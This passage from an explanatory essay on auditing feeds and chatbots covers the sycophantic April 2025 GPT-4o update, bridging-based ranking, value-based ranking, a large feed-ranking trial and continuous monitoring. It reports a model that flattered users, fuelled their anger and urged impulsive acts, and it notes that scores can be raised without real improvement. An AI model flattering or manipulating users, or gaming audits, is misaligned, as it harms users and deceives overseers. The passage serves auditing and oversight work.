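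A real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the company's checks had failed:

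- **Training:** The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.
- **Automated tests:** The results looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- **Trial with users:** The small group who tried the new version seemed to like it.
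- **Expert testers:** Some thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes an earlier statement in which the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when quantitative metrics looked good.

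The case supports the main worry of Williams and colleagues, though OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data from that of the other changes. The flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognise the problem within days. But if the model had flattered only the 2% of people most likely to act on it, there might have been too few complaints to notice.

### Whose values should decide?

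An auditor who knew exactly what each person values would still have to deal with disagreement. A post that delights one user may humiliate another, and a feed that satisfies every individual could still make a country harder to govern. Designers have tried three main ways to handle these problems.

**Individual control** lets people decide for themselves, which respects their autonomy and avoids giving a company the power to choose their values. OpenAI argued in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. But individual control doesn't protect people from the effects of other users' choices. For example, the Twitter users who got the tweets they wanted saw fewer attacks on themselves but about as many on their opponents. Control also helps little if people cannot find the settings or if the settings stop working after a few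 days.

**Bridging-based ranking** favours material that appeals to people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, in which X's users write and rate notes that correct misleading posts. In simplified form, the system models each rating like this:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model estimates the viewpoints from the pattern of ratings. If only right-leaning raters like a note, the viewpoint term accounts for their ratings and the note's helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when raters on both sides like the note, because viewpoint can't explain their agreement. X publishes notes that score highly enough.

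Views that win broad agreement are not always true or fair. If two large groups both dislike a justified complaint from a small minority, bridging would rank it low. People can also manipulate the system. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes, and research showing that accounts can gain influence by pretending to agree across party lines. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) questions the use of a single line to represent everyone's viewpoint. A note that unites left and right might still divide religious and secular people, and the basic model, which has only one line, cannot record that division.

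*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of such ideas on ordinary feeds. For up to six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 Americans saw either their normal Facebook, X and Reddit feeds or one of five alternatives delivered through a browser extension. The outcome in the table combines people's feelings about the two parties with their willingness to have friends on the other side.

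| Alternative feed | Change in polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Raise posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Raise those posts and lower insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Replace political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | Not significant |
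| Add news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |
| All five combined | −0.027 |

The fourth feed is the closest to the bridging used by Community Notes, although it relied on a language model's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would like rather than on their own responses. All five feeds had estimated effects in the direction of less polarisation, but only two of these were statistically significant, so the trial cannot show that those two feeds worked better than the others.

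Overall, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1-degree change in the earlier re-ranking experiment on X, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party. In the new trial, part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, and whether that is an improvement depends on one's values.

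The trial had ten main outcomes, and the combined effect on polarisation was significant at the 5% level. If none of the feeds had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one such result. The earlier experiment's result was in a similar direction, which makes a fluke less likely. The trial found no significant change in well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

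The side effects matter as much to an auditor. People spent about 20 more seconds a day on X and less time on Facebook and Reddit. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly in the groups that received extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. The feed with added news therefore meets the criterion of reducing polarisation but not that of improving users' experience. A single combined score would hide this conflict, so an auditor should report polarisation and user experience separately and name the main criterion before seeing the data.

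**Ranking by declared values** gives individuals a different kind of control. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people set the importance of 19 basic values. GPT-4o scored how strongly each post expressed each value, and the system used both sets of numbers to rank the feed. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

post's score = sum over all values of (importance to the user × strength in the post)

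Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 3 and personal success a weight of 1. A post about volunteering that scores 4 for caring and 0 for success gets 12 points. A post about a promotion that scores 0 for caring and 5 for success gets 5 points. In experiments, people used the controls to create feeds that reflected their chosen values and differed substantially from engagement-based ones.

This method makes the trade-offs visible, which is an advantage over a hidden formula. But the result depends on how a language model interprets each post, and people disagree about what a post expresses. Some will see patriotism where others see hostility to foreigners. Declared values can also become outdated, like the earlier preferences of the man in therapy. A feed that matches a person's values may also show them little that challenges those values. Testing whether people can build such a feed does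 not show that they are better off after a year of using it.

None of the three methods is neutral. Individual control is probably enough for a feed of hobby videos, since the choices mostly affect the person who makes them. Bridging suits notes and political discussion better, if the auditor checks how it affects small minorities. Some limits should apply regardless of what users want or what parties agree on, such as not promoting self-harm to children.

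### Testing a system that keeps changing

Any verdict applies only to the version the auditor tested. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT, so a single yearly test would have provided little evidence about most of them.

**Continuous monitoring** repeats the same tests at short intervals and after every update. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for about four days. A monthly test on a date unrelated to the release would have had about a 13% chance (4 ÷ 30) of falling within that period, and a weekly test a 57% chance. A daily test would have caught the problem, but only if the test measured flattery.

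Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% each week, an auditor has a 93% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Repeating every positive test on fresh accounts, and raising the alarm only if the repeat is also positive, would cut this to about 12% if the errors are independent. The auditor should also keep some tests secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise, a company may improve its scores without improving its system, as happened when Williams and colleagues added safety examples to their training.

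**Long-term surveys** can detect changes that don't show up in usage figures. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, time on X went up while people's reported experiences got slightly worse. The team cites industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so a two-week test may measure only their first reaction. Keeping people in a long study is difficult. Responses fell from 16,823 in the sign-up survey to 3,739 in the last one, although the researchers found no significant differences between those who left and those who stayed.

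Surveys need a control group and should be combined with other evidence. Epstein and colleagues found that users overestimated how well X's algorithm matched their values. People may also get used to a poor feed and stop complaining, which would look like an improvement if the auditor measured only satisfaction.

Independent replication tests whether a result depends on one team's choices. When Epstein and colleagues repeated their own study, the gap between the parties remained, but the correlation for Republicans changed from slightly negative to slightly positive (0.04). The claim that X's algorithm works against Democrats' values is therefore better supported than the claim that it works against everyone's.

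A repeat by the same team cannot expose a mistake in a method that both studies share. Epstein and Jahanbakhsh worked on both the audit of X and the feed that ranks posts by declared values, and both projects use the same theory of values and language models to label posts. Martin Saveski helped run both the re-ranking experiment on X and the larger trial on three platforms. The larger trial also shared tools with many earlier studies. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a lecture about the project, Budak (2026) discussed its reliance on toxicity scores and the difficulty of constructing outcomes. A more demanding replication would use a different team, different labels and a different measure of what people value, and would ask users to check a sample of the labels.
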